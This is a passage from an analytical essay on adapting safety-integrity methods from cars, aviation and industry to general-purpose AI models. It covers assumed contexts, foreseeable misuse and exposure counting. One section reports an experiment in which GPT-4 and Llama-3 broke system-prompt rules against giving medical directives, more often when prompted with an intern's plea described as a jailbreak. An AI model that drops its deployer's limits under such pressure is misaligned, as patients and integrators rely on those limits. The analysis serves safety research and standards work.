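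5. Compare the assumptions with the real product. The integrator does its own hazard analysis, checks the resulting requirements against the assumed ones, and checks that its product satisfies the assumptions of use.
6. Handle mismatches. According to ZVEI, the integrator must either add safety measures or conclude that the part is unsuitable.

The comparison in step 5 can give different results even for similar machines. Šljivo and colleagues considered the software in a giant loader that works on closed construction sites and in a small one that often works outside them. The giant loader's tasks don't need much precision, so a slightly wrong stopping position is only a quality issue. In the small loader, the same error is a safety issue rated ASIL B, and the integrator needs a better angle sensor and a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position.

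Some of the conditions apply to every machine. For example, every integrator must set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, above which the software switches off. Other conditions, such as the sensor's accuracy, matter only to integrators who need a particular guarantee. A model developer could divide its conditions the same way, with a few that apply to every customer and optional ones that customers meet only if they need a specific guarantee.

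### What a chipmaker assumes

A supplier publishes its assumptions in a safety manual. STMicroelectronics' *Safety Manual for SPC570S family* (2015) covers a microcontroller for automotive uses up to ASIL D. The company didn't know which system the chip would control, so it chose a safety goal that would make sense in many: the chip must not spend 10 milliseconds or more outside its safe states. The chip is in a safe state when it is off, in reset, working correctly or openly signaling an internal error.

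The 10 milliseconds stands for the time that a car can tolerate a faulty chip before the fault becomes dangerous. STMicroelectronics calls the figure a conservative rule of thumb, because the true value depends on the application. Many of its other assumptions are just as concrete:

- the chip runs for at most 12 hours before it restarts;
- it operates for 20,000 hours over a life of 20 years, at a stated mix of temperatures;
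- once it signals an error, the system around it can stay safe without its help;
- the application notices if the chip keeps switching between normal operation and reset.

A carmaker that can't meet an assumption can show that an alternative works equally well, show that the issue is irrelevant to its product, or estimate how much the failure rate increases. If it does none of these, the failure analysis that comes with the chip is no longer valid. Microchip, another chipmaker, sets nearly identical terms. But Microchip's *Mission Profile* lists the tolerable fault time as "application-dependent", so a supplier can leave an entry blank if its customers can fill it in.

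An AI developer would do well to make its conditions as specific as these, so that someone can check whether they are met. A carmaker can find out whether its system restarts the chip every 12 hours, but nobody could check a condition such as "use the chip responsibly".

### Required SIL and achieved capability

In IEC 61508 terms, the level a supplier obtains this way is a systematic capability (SC), not the SIL that a function in the buyer's product requires.

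Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, gives the example of a temperature sensor rated SC 2. Its safety manual limits the graded function to measuring from 0 to 100 °C, to within 2 degrees, and sending the reading as an electrical current, so the rating doesn't cover a reading at 150 °C. Reeve also shows a sample data sheet for a position sensor in which the manufacturer excludes the digital communications from safety-related use. A supplier can therefore grade one function of a part and leave the others ungraded, as the developer of a general-purpose model would need to do.

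Sales literature often blurs the distinction. *SIL Claims for Equipment*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, explains that "SIL 2" on a component means it is capable of use in a SIL 2 application. Engineers must still analyze the complete loop, including every component, to determine the function's SIL. The IEC lists a clearer separation of required SIL and achieved capability among the main changes in the third edition of Part 1. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

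Systematic capability suits a supplied model much better than a required SIL does. Capability depends on how a component was built, which its developer knows. The developer cannot know that a school next to the plant has raised the required SIL. Keeping the two separate also lets the integrator see shortfalls. If a function needs SIL 3 and the model supports only SC 1, something else must provide the missing protection.

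Reeve explains that combining redundant elements can raise systematic capability (SC) at most one level above that of the weakest element, however many the designer adds, and only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Five SC 1 models therefore could not serve a SIL 3 function. Five copies of the same model would not even reach SC 2, because they share every flaw.

A manufacturer can demonstrate systematic capability by following the standard's full development process, by showing that the component has proved reliable in use, or, for existing software, by meeting a separate set of requirements. The third route matters most for software written without a safety standard in mind.

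### Reusable software in aviation

Aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment, so software that wasn't tied to a particular aircraft was awkward to approve. According to a 2003 FAA notice, a developer who wanted to reuse software had to submit the evidence again and repeat the work for each system, or trace it back to an earlier approval and defend that approval's validity. Operating systems were especially difficult because one common form of approval, the technical standard order, applies to avionics functions and the hardware that performs them. In Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), a certification manager at Honeywell explains that an operating system therefore could not get one.

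The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular (AC 20-148) that is still active, lets the agency accept a component that is only part of an aircraft system's software. The developer meets some of the objectives in DO-178, and the integrator or the applicant for approval is responsible for the rest. Aviation Today reports that an integrator can take credit for the developer's work without necessarily seeing it, as long as the code and the accompanying data stay the same.

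That last arrangement would appeal to AI developers, who are reluctant to show customers their training data and internal tests. A hospital could rely on evidence it never sees, provided a competent authority had seen it. For general-purpose models, somebody would have to take the FAA's role. The condition that nothing changes would be harder to accept, because each update to a hosted model would end the credit until someone had reviewed the new version.

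### The Linux precedent

The nearest precedent for a general-purpose model is probably a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which runs phones, servers and factory machines. Thousands of developers wrote Linux without following a safety standard, and they don't know what any particular copy will be used for.

The SIL2LinuxMP project, led by the German industry group OSADL, tried to qualify a small Linux system for SIL 2. It used the route for existing software, which meant using development records to judge how carefully people had written and reviewed the code. The project ended without a certified kernel (the core of the operating system). In 2019 the Linux Foundation started a successor, ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications). ELISA develops shared methods, analyses and tools, but it doesn't certify a kernel, and the company that builds each product remains responsible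 for it.

Two commercial suppliers, Elektrobit and Red Hat, have both had Linux-based automotive products assessed against ASIL B. These assessments cover particular products with their own conditions of use, not Linux in general.

General-purpose software has therefore obtained a safety integrity level without having a fixed purpose, although it took years of work and the level is a middling one. But an operating system has an advantage over an AI model because its individual services have definite right results. A request to reserve memory, for example, either works as documented or it doesn't. Engineers can also list the services that a safety application needs and concentrate on those.

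Carmakers can also leave general-purpose software ungraded and protect everything else from it. In what ZVEI calls a mixed ASIL design, ordinary software shares a computer with safety-related software, and a separate mechanism either prevents the ordinary software from interfering or detects interference in time. That mechanism must meet the highest ASIL of any safety requirement on the computer. For many products that contain an AI model, this seems better than grading the model, because the mechanism can be small and conventional.

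Suppliers who build on other suppliers' parts also inherit the assumptions made for those parts. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Manual Template*, for an open-source automotive software platform, includes the assumption that the underlying operating system is already qualified. A company that buys an AI product built on another company's model may likewise have to check both the product's conditions and the model's.

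### An assumed context for a model

A developer who wants to write an assumed context needs to know what it should contain. Khlaaf offers five categories for an AI system's operational design domain:

- the application or domain;
- the users and other people with a role in the system;
- the "vector", which includes the interfaces through which data enters and output leaves;
- the protected characteristics of people whom the system might harm, such as age, race, language and disability;
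- the assets at stake, including data, money and equipment.

She asks assessors to go through every category, even where they see no risk. To show why protected characteristics matter, she gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers in people with darker skin because its training data didn't adequately represent them. The category is most useful if the developer widens it to everyone the output affects, such as a hospital patient who never uses the model but may receive the wrong drug because of it.

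Leaving aside which uses a developer should assume, suppose it has assumed that the model will summarize hospital medication records. The context might look like this.

| Category | Assumed context |
|---|---|
| Application | Summarizing an inpatient's medicines, doses and allergies from the hospital's records. The model does not recommend treatment. |
| Users | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who can open the original record and have time to do so |
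| Interface | Text in and text out, through the hospital's own software, with no tools that act on other systems |
| Assets | Patient records, and the prescribing system that staff use after reading the summary |
| People affected | Adult inpatients, including people too ill to notice a mistake and people whose age, pregnancy or kidney disease makes a wrong dose more dangerous |

Like the wheel loader's developers, the developer would then assume a safety goal, assign an assumed level to that goal, and derive requirements from it. The goal might be that no summary omits or misstates a medicine, dose or allergy in the record. One requirement might be that the model marks any entry it can't interpret instead of guessing. Another developer could fill in the same five categories for code review or customer service and reach a different level for the same model.

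### Four assumptions put to the test

The value of an assumption of use depends on whether the integrator can verify it and whether the developer can enforce it if the integrator doesn't check. Four candidate assumptions for the hospital manual differ considerably on these criteria.

| Assumption of use | Can the hospital verify it? | Can the developer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital uses the exact model version named in the manual. | Yes, if the developer labels versions and keeps them unchanged | Yes, while the developer hosts the model. No, once the hospital has the weights and can train them further. |
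| The model has no means of creating or changing a prescription. | Yes, by inspecting the permissions of the surrounding software | Partly. A hosting developer can see which tools the hospital offers the model, but not what the hospital's software does with its text. |
| Every record is complete, in English and about an adult. | Mostly. Software can check language and age, but completeness is harder. | Partly, by training the model to refuse other records |
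| A clinician compares each medicine and dose with the original record before acting on the summary. | Only indirectly. Logs can show that someone opened the record, not that they compared anything. | No |

The assumptions about the version and about prescriptions are close to what a chipmaker would write. The one about prescriptions probably does the most for safety, because a wrong summary has to pass through a person before it can hurt anybody. The third assumption is weak if the developer relies on the model to refuse a child's record, because the model would then be enforcing its own limits. An ordinary filter in the hospital's software would be more trustworthy.

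The fourth assumption fails both tests. It is also the one a developer would most like to make, because it seems to make every serious error harmless. A developer may still include it as advice, but shouldn't use it to lower the assumed level.

Chipmakers can't enforce their assumptions either. That matters less in the car industry where, according to ZVEI, most contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance with ISO 26262, and independent people assess the work at higher ASILs. A small company that adds a model to its website may have no safety engineer or assessor. But a developer that hosts its model, unlike a chipmaker, can watch for requests outside the assumed context and cut off a customer who keeps sending them. A hospital, though, has good reasons not to let an outside company read its patients' records.

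### Where the analogy breaks

STMicroelectronics defines correct operation of its chip as the safety-relevant modules operating according to specification, and much of its safety concept depends on that definition. The chip contains duplicated processing circuits that should produce the same results, and it can signal an error when they differ, so the carmaker has to plan for only a few known states. A language model has no complete specification of correct output to compare its answers with. If it leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the summary still reads smoothly, and the model can enter the safe state of "openly signaling an internal error" only if it detects the mistake.

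Šljivo and colleagues write each condition as a contract, with an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee about the component. One guarantee, for example, is that their software will be inactive whenever the machine is moving faster than the set limit. Engineers can check this by reading the code and testing it. The equivalent contract for the hospital would be that if the record is complete and in English, every allergy in it will appear in the summary. The developer can write the assumption, but instead of a guarantee it can only report how often the model got this right on test records. I think the missing guarantee limits the level more than the missing context does, since a careful developer can at least assume a context.

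Surplus abilities are another difficulty. A part made for many customers usually does things that a particular customer doesn't need, and ZVEI explains that ISO 26262 requires the integrator to deal with them, for example by making sure they stay deactivated. Aviation projects may have to remove the unused code, which produces a special version that loses the benefit of having been qualified across many projects. Almost everything a general-purpose model can do is surplus for any one use. The hospital wants summaries, but the same model can also recommend doses, write poetry or explain how to pick a lock, and engineers can't find and remove the part that recommends doses. Further training can make the model less likely to do such things, but it also produces a new version that needs new evidence.

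Assumptions about people are weaker than assumptions about equipment. One condition in Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* is that the integrator's code monitors the device's status registers, periodically or continuously, and acts on faults. Code will do this as reliably on its millionth check as on its first, but a tired pharmacist who has read 200 correct summaries may not read the next one closely. Finding out how well human checking works in practice takes evidence, but a manual can at least state exactly what it assumes. Khlaaf complains that developers often put a "human in the loop" without a clear purpose, and that the lack of detail about the person's role obscures the risks. For example, "a clinician reviews the output" could mean that the clinician corrects errors, is accountable for the decision, or only slows the process down.

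This approach fails most seriously when a product has no integrator. Šljivo and colleagues point out that a safety element out of context can be a component of an item (the complete vehicle-level system that ISO 26262 analyzes) but can't be the item itself. When a developer offers a chat assistant directly to the public, the assistant is the finished product, and no second company does a hazard analysis, compares it with the manual and adds what is missing. Terms of service that tell people not to rely on the assistant for medical advice resemble an assumption of use, but only the user can meet that condition, and the user probably hasn't read it.

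For such a product, the developer is the integrator, so it should analyze the hazards of the assistant as people actually use it. The developer can't keep an assumption that its own usage data contradicts. If many people ask the assistant about their medicines, medical advice is part of the operating context, even if the terms of service exclude it. Those data also give the developer an advantage over a chipmaker, which seldom sees what its customers' customers do.

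## Choosing the worst reasonably foreseeable use

A developer could write an assumed context for almost any use of a general-purpose model, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which uses to analyze. Safety engineers already have a rule in which they start with the supplier's intended use, add reasonably foreseeable misuse, and set the safety integrity level based on the most harmful case.

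### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards. Intended use follows the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behavior.

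ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, and ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, define reasonably foreseeable misuse in nearly the same words. ISO 12100 gives examples of predictable behavior: an operator loses concentration, takes the easiest way to finish a job, or feels pressure to keep the machine running. ISO 14971 notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act adds another cause of misuse, interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That matters for AI agents because a program may send a model requests that no person would type.

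Suppliers don't fully control what counts as intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's intended purpose under the Act depends on the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. An advertisement can therefore turn a misuse into an intended use. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) presents success stories about a woman who entered her mother's symptoms and was warned of a possible stroke, and a man who had ChatGPT review his medication list. These stories make it hard to call symptom checking a misuse. Martin and Peile argue in *AI in Medicine* that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health assistant, includes diagnosis from symptoms.

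If a supplier doesn't say what a product is for, Guide 51 defines its intended use by patterns of use. Records of what people do with a model that has no stated purpose therefore describe its intended use as well as its misuse.

Any other use, such as deciding how many tablets to take by counting the lines in a chatbot's poem, is unforeseeable. Engineers can leave such a use out of the analysis until there is evidence that people do it.

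### Why the worst conceivable use is not the test

Any component has a conceivable lethal use. For example, someone could use a passenger's reading lamp to signal to a hijacker. If the worst conceivable use set the level, the lamp would need as much rigor as the autopilot, and the analysis would no longer separate high-risk components from low-risk ones. Engineers would also struggle to derive requirements from such a use, because they need a described sequence of events.

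The best argument for the stricter test is that developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it, so they won't foresee everything that happens. That is a reason to test capabilities widely and repeat the analysis as evidence arrives, but it doesn't help anyone rate a use that nobody can describe yet.

### From a list of uses to a level

The selection takes five steps.

1. Collect candidate uses. Marketing shows what the supplier encourages, usage data show what people do, capability tests show what the model could do for them, and incident reports show what has already gone wrong.
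2. Write a harm path for each candidate, from the request to the injury. Name the person who acts on the output and anything that might stop the error.
3. Drop the candidates that fail a stated test of foreseeability.
4. Rate the severity of the harm at the end of each remaining path.
5. For each function, take the highest rating.

The definitions don't include a test precise enough for step 3, so the team has to write one. Under one workable test, a use counts as reasonably foreseeable if the supplier promotes it, if usage data or incident reports show people doing it, or if the model can do it and people already do the same with a similar product, such as a search engine. Every later step in the harm path must also be predictable behavior or a known kind of model error. The team should settle the test before it rates severity, because otherwise it will be tempted to find the most severe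 case unforeseeable.

| Candidate use | Harm path | Foreseeable? | Worst credible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a dose of fever medicine at night | The model confuses milligrams with milliliters, and the parent follows it | Yes. People ask chatbots about medicines and about their children's health. | Death of a child |
| A tenant asks how to fight an eviction | The model gives the wrong deadline, and the tenant misses it | Yes. People ask chatbots about eviction. | Loss of a home |
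| An engineer asks at what pressure a relief valve should open | The model gives a figure for a different vessel, and nobody checks it | Only with evidence that engineers do this | Several deaths |
| A reader counts the lines of a poem to choose a number of tablets | The poem is long | No | Not rated |

The usual severity scales don't cover the eviction. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a developer that wants to cover legal or financial losses must add its own scale. Among the physical harms, the relief valve case would set the maximum severity if it counted as reasonably foreseeable, and otherwise the child's dose would. The team therefore needs good evidence about who asks the model what.

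### Three ways to generate candidates

A team that relies only on its own imagination will miss uses. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) offers a catalog of risk sources for general-purpose AI as a checklist. By its own account, the catalog isn't exhaustive, and readers must judge for themselves how likely or severe each risk is. Many entries concern how a model is made, such as the difficulty of filtering large web datasets. These entries help a team see why a model might be wrong, but they don't identify who will rely on the wrong answer.

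In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) make it a priority for developers to identify reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses". They also ask whether correlated failures across several high-stakes fields could add up to a catastrophe. This question is valuable because analyzing each product separately would miss a flaw that affects hospitals and banks at the same time. Their leading examples of misuse are disinformation, toxic or illegal content and help with weapons. A team working from those examples could easily overlook well-meaning users, such as a parent asking about a child's fever. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that applications in particular sectors may need further guidance.

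System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for tracing how harm arises from the interaction of people, software and organizations. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and draw a boundary around what somebody can control. They then map who or what controls each process and what feedback that controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether giving it, omitting it, mistiming it, or applying it for too long or too briefly could be dangerous. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous action.

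*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin dosing system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA can identify hazards that testing a model alone would miss. In the sepsis case, the warning model could have acceptable accuracy in tests, and a doctor who trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the model also becomes a controller, even though it is nominally an adviser.

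The image generators were harder, because people can use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to determine whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing a specific output instead. STPA therefore produces good harm paths, but only after somebody has chosen a use.

STPA is also slow. The insulin case took monthly meetings over eight months, and the image case took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts compare their lists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends the method to the most capable models. A sensible approach is to find uses in marketing and usage data, check for gaps with the catalog and the Berkeley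 profile of Barrett and colleagues, and save STPA for the few candidates that might set the maximum.

### What people ask chatbots

People routinely ask general-purpose AI models about health. OpenAI reports that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million US conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, found that one in ten was mainly about health, making it the most common subject.

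Many of these questions are general, but some concern a particular patient. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant. In nearly one in five, users asked about personal symptoms, test results or conditions, and one in seven of those conversations concerned someone else, such as a child or an aging parent. Medication safety and the health and development of infants and children each made up 6.8 percent of the symptom questions. Treating minor injuries at home made up 12.1 percent of the questions about conditions and care.

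Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, also examined the answers. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated 202,590 conversations, of which 15,555 were about health. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and each conversation was scored by its worst answer. Depending on the country, 20.6 to 26.3 percent of health conversations scored 3 or lower, which counted as high-risk. The figure was 33 to 48 percent for questions about symptoms and conditions, and 8 to 12 percent for general information.

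When the rating model also had access to what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, is usually harmless for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A harm path therefore has to describe the person as well as the question.

These rates are uncertain because no clinician graded the answers, the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and scoring by the worst answer penalizes long conversations. But a foreseeability test requires only evidence that people ask such questions and act on the answers, not an exact rate. The evidence that people ask them is very strong.

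*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examined 1,367 conversations with legal content and found that 71.1 percent sought personal or practical guidance. The most common request, at 52.1 percent, was for advice about the user's rights and options. The study deliberately oversampled legal conversations, so its figures don't show how common such requests are overall. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a Stanford study rated 12 percent of Claude conversations with actionable tasks as high-stakes, but nearly a quarter of those about legal and financial guidance.

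Anthropic found that about 38,000 of 639,000 Claude conversations in March and April 2026 asked what the user personally should do. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. These health and wellness conversations were about 1.6 percent of the total, far below the Rutgers figure, because Anthropic left out requests for general information.

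Reported harms and public warnings also make it hard for a developer to call medical use unforeseeable. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) cites documented harms, including suicides, linked to chatbots that people use for mental health support. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

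### Telling the model not to

A developer might hope to exclude medical advice by instructing the model not to give it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorized it as a medical device, and that it therefore must not give specific directives on diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

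Both models then received questions about preventive care, followed by questions about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Each of the five scenarios ran five times, giving 25 emergency answers per model. Both models followed the rules in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke them every time and Llama-3 broke them 52 percent of the time. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance did not change the overall rates.

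The researchers also tried a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do. With the basic instructions, 80 percent of GPT-4's answers and 36 percent of Llama-3's broke the rules. With the FDA examples added, 68 percent of GPT-4's answers and 76 percent of Llama-3's did.

The sample is small and the models are old, so these percentages may not apply to current products. Even so, an instruction relies on the model to enforce its own limits.

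Breaking the rules was sometimes better than following them. GPT-4's suggestions included calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but that judgment is hard to reconcile with their table, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for stroke, anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

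### Deliberate attack

Attacks are predictable human behavior too, but safety standards mostly leave the details to security standards. The second edition of IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider malevolent or unauthorized action when they identify hazards. If they find a security threat reasonably foreseeable, the standard points them to a separate security analysis. IEC 62443 covers this for industrial control systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 for cars. The four security levels in IEC 62443 depend on the attacker, from level 1, which protects against casual or accidental violations, to level 4, which protects against highly motivated specialists with extensive resources.

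This division works fairly well for a chemical reactor, because an intruder mostly triggers hazards the plant already has. Too much pressure bursts the vessel whether the cause is a fault or a saboteur, so the safety analysis has already rated the severity. With a general-purpose model, though, an attacker can create hazards that honest users never would, such as a biological weapon. If the safety team leaves all attacks to the security team, its list may omit the case that should set the maximum.

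The team should therefore run the selection once for honest use and once for attack, and keep both results. For attack, the team needs to judge foreseeability differently, by asking whether people with the necessary means and motive plausibly exist and whether the model would add much to what they could do without it. With separate results, the team can also see which functions need simulated attacks as well as ordinary tests.

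The intern's plea in Weissman and colleagues' experiment is hard to classify. It was a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model break its rules, but a frightened intern might type the same words in good faith. The case therefore belongs in the analysis of honest use.

### Does every model end up at the top level?

The main objection to a worst-use rule is that it assigns every model the same level. People ask nearly every chatbot about medicines, and a wrong answer can cause a death, which is enough to reach S3, the highest severity class in ISO 26262. If every model is rated at or near the top level, the rating can't help a buyer choose a model or a developer decide where to concentrate its effort.

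Limiting the rule to highly capable models wouldn't solve this. A weak model that answers questions about doses has the same worst honest use as a strong one, and its answers may be worse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the "mini" versions of ChatGPT models had higher high-risk rates than the full-size versions.

Grading each function separately answers much of the objection. Every airliner has functions at DAL A, but the levels are still useful because they distinguish pitch control from reading lamps on the same airplane. Similarly, a chat assistant could need the strictest level for withholding help with weapons, a lower level for recognizing a medical emergency, and none for writing poetry.

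Engineers can give functions different levels only if a failure in one can't disturb another. Under IEC 61508, parts that several safety functions share must meet the highest of their SILs unless the developer shows that the functions are sufficiently independent. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to write poems and recommend drug doses, and retraining it to write better poems may change the doses it recommends. The model's training and testing would therefore have to meet the strictest level, while the filters and tools around it could have their own levels.

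**Excluding a use** works if something other than the model enforces the exclusion. For example, if a hospital builds its summary software without a box for typing questions, nurses can't ask it for a dose. Terms of service don't prevent a use in this way. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, merely stating an exclusion is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes the excluded use. The guidelines also treat broadly marketed products as high-risk by default.

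Partial limits fall between these extremes. A general model trained further for one medical task still has other abilities, which *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes as at odds with risk management under EU medical device law. Topic filters make mistakes. Mohseni and Spanakis trained small classifiers to recognize requests for legal guidance, and the best one was right in 86 percent of 200 test conversations. In 31.4 percent of the conversations that sought guidance, the request came only after the opening message, so a filter would have to follow the whole conversation. If a filter is the only thing that excludes a dangerous use, it becomes a safety function itself and needs the safety integrity level that the use would have required.

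Excluding a use can also hurt people. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when many users have few other places to ask. An integrity level doesn't measure a use's benefits, so somebody has to weigh them before blocking the use.

Weighting each use by its likelihood, as ISO 26262 does with exposure, spreads the levels out further. Combining the Rutgers and Copilot figures gives a rough result if we assume that bad health advice can kill (S3), that fewer than 90 percent of users would catch the error (C3), and that the share of conversations approximates the share of operating time.

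| How the analyst defines the use | Share of all conversations | Exposure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any health question | About 10% | E3 or E4 | ASIL C or D |
| A question about personal symptoms or conditions | About 2% | E3 | ASIL C |
| A symptom question about a child's health or development | At most 0.14% | E2 | ASIL B |

The danger to a feverish child is the same in every row, but the level falls as the analyst defines the use more narrowly. Carmakers could lower an ASIL in the same way, but ISO 26262 forbids them to divide driving situations so finely that the ASIL becomes inappropriately low. A model developer needs the same rule, and could follow it by fixing its categories of use before looking up their shares. Even then, a category with a tiny share can include many conversations when the total is very large.

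The share of requests for each use also changes over time. Writing fell from 34 to 21 percent of ChatGPT requests after July 2024, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). A safety integrity level that depends on likelihood therefore needs a date for its next review.

Likelihood is least useful for setting the integrity level when an attack could be catastrophic. Such attacks may make up a tiny share of requests, attackers can change their behavior as soon as a method works, and one success may be enough to cause the catastrophe. Severity alone should determine the level for functions that guard against these attacks, as it does in aviation.

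## Counting exposure across all deployments

Questions about a child's symptoms make up at most about 0.14 percent of chatbot conversations, a share small enough to lower the automotive safety integrity level to ASIL B. But a service with a billion conversations a day would get up to about 1.4 million of these questions daily. Because the level depends on the share of such questions rather than their number, it doesn't reflect how many children might be hurt.

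A model's aggregate exposure is the total number of occasions, across all its deployments, on which it could cause harm. Safety authorities disagree about whether such a total should affect how strictly a product is built.

### Cars: the number of vehicles doesn't count

Under clause 6.4.3.6 of ISO 26262-3, analysts must ignore the number of vehicles equipped with an item when they rate exposure. They must assume that every vehicle has it. According to a note to the clause, an optional feature therefore cannot receive a lower exposure rating just because few cars have it. For trucks and buses, analysts must also ignore how many vehicles of a type exist and how many have a given configuration.

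The clause rules out lowering an item's rating because it is rare or raising it because it is common. A steering system gets the same ASIL in ten million family cars as in a thousand sports cars. This makes sense from a driver's point of view, because a steering failure is no less dangerous in a rare car.

An AI developer should adopt at least the ban on lowering the level because a system has few users. Otherwise a company could argue for a lower level while its model has few customers, then keep that level as it gains more.

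### Aircraft: where one in a billion comes from

The aviation target for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, started from an estimated accident rate. The FAA traces the target to British certification work on Concorde in the 1960s.

1. The British authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. It estimated that hazards from the design of aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents. All such hazards together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
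3. Showing that an airplane met this total would have meant analyzing every hazard and adding up the results, which was impractical. The authority assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. It gave each condition an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, calls the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption. The FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates the failure can occur.

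The target is a rate per hour, so it doesn't get stricter as more airplanes enter service. But the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure condition does depend on fleet size, because the condition must not be expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. For example, 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.06, which fits the definition. With 20,000 such airplanes, the expected number is 1.2, so the same rate no longer fits.

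A language model accumulates uses much faster. At a billion queries a day, it answers 365 billion a year. To keep the expected number of failures that year at 0.06, it could fail on only about one query in six trillion.

### Industrial plant: limits for individuals and for large accidents

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers both the risk to each person and the risk of accidents that kill many people. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives guideline limits for both.

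| Risk | Frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Unacceptable above this, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed in society's wider interest | 1 in 10,000 a year | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of any individual | 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable above this |

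In HSE's framework, people may tolerate a risk between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable regions for the sake of its benefits, if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE is moving the framework to web pages and doesn't intend to change its principles.

The limit for large accidents is based on the risk from industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies this limit directly only to major industrial installations, and warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crowd crushes in stadiums. Nobody has set an equivalent limit for AI models by this method.

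HSE also recognizes that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept. Averages can also hide unfairness. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which was below the broadly acceptable limit. HSE still took firm enforcement action where appropriate, because some landlords were skipping safety checks and endangering their tenants. Similarly, a chatbot's average risk is a poor guide to the risk for a user with an eating disorder who asks about fasting.

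### How to count failures

The arithmetic depends on N, the number of uses in some period, and p, the probability that a use leads to the failure in question.

- Expected failures = N × p
- Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
- After n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n

The last formula, often called the rule of three, gives the highest p at which a clean run of n tests would still happen at least 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p.

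Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and fails dangerously on one in 100 million. Then

1,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 10

so it fails about ten times a day. Suppose also that the developer ran 100,000 tests before release. With this failure rate, the tests had a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. But a clean result only bounds p at 3 in 100,000, and

1,000,000,000 × 0.00003 = 30,000

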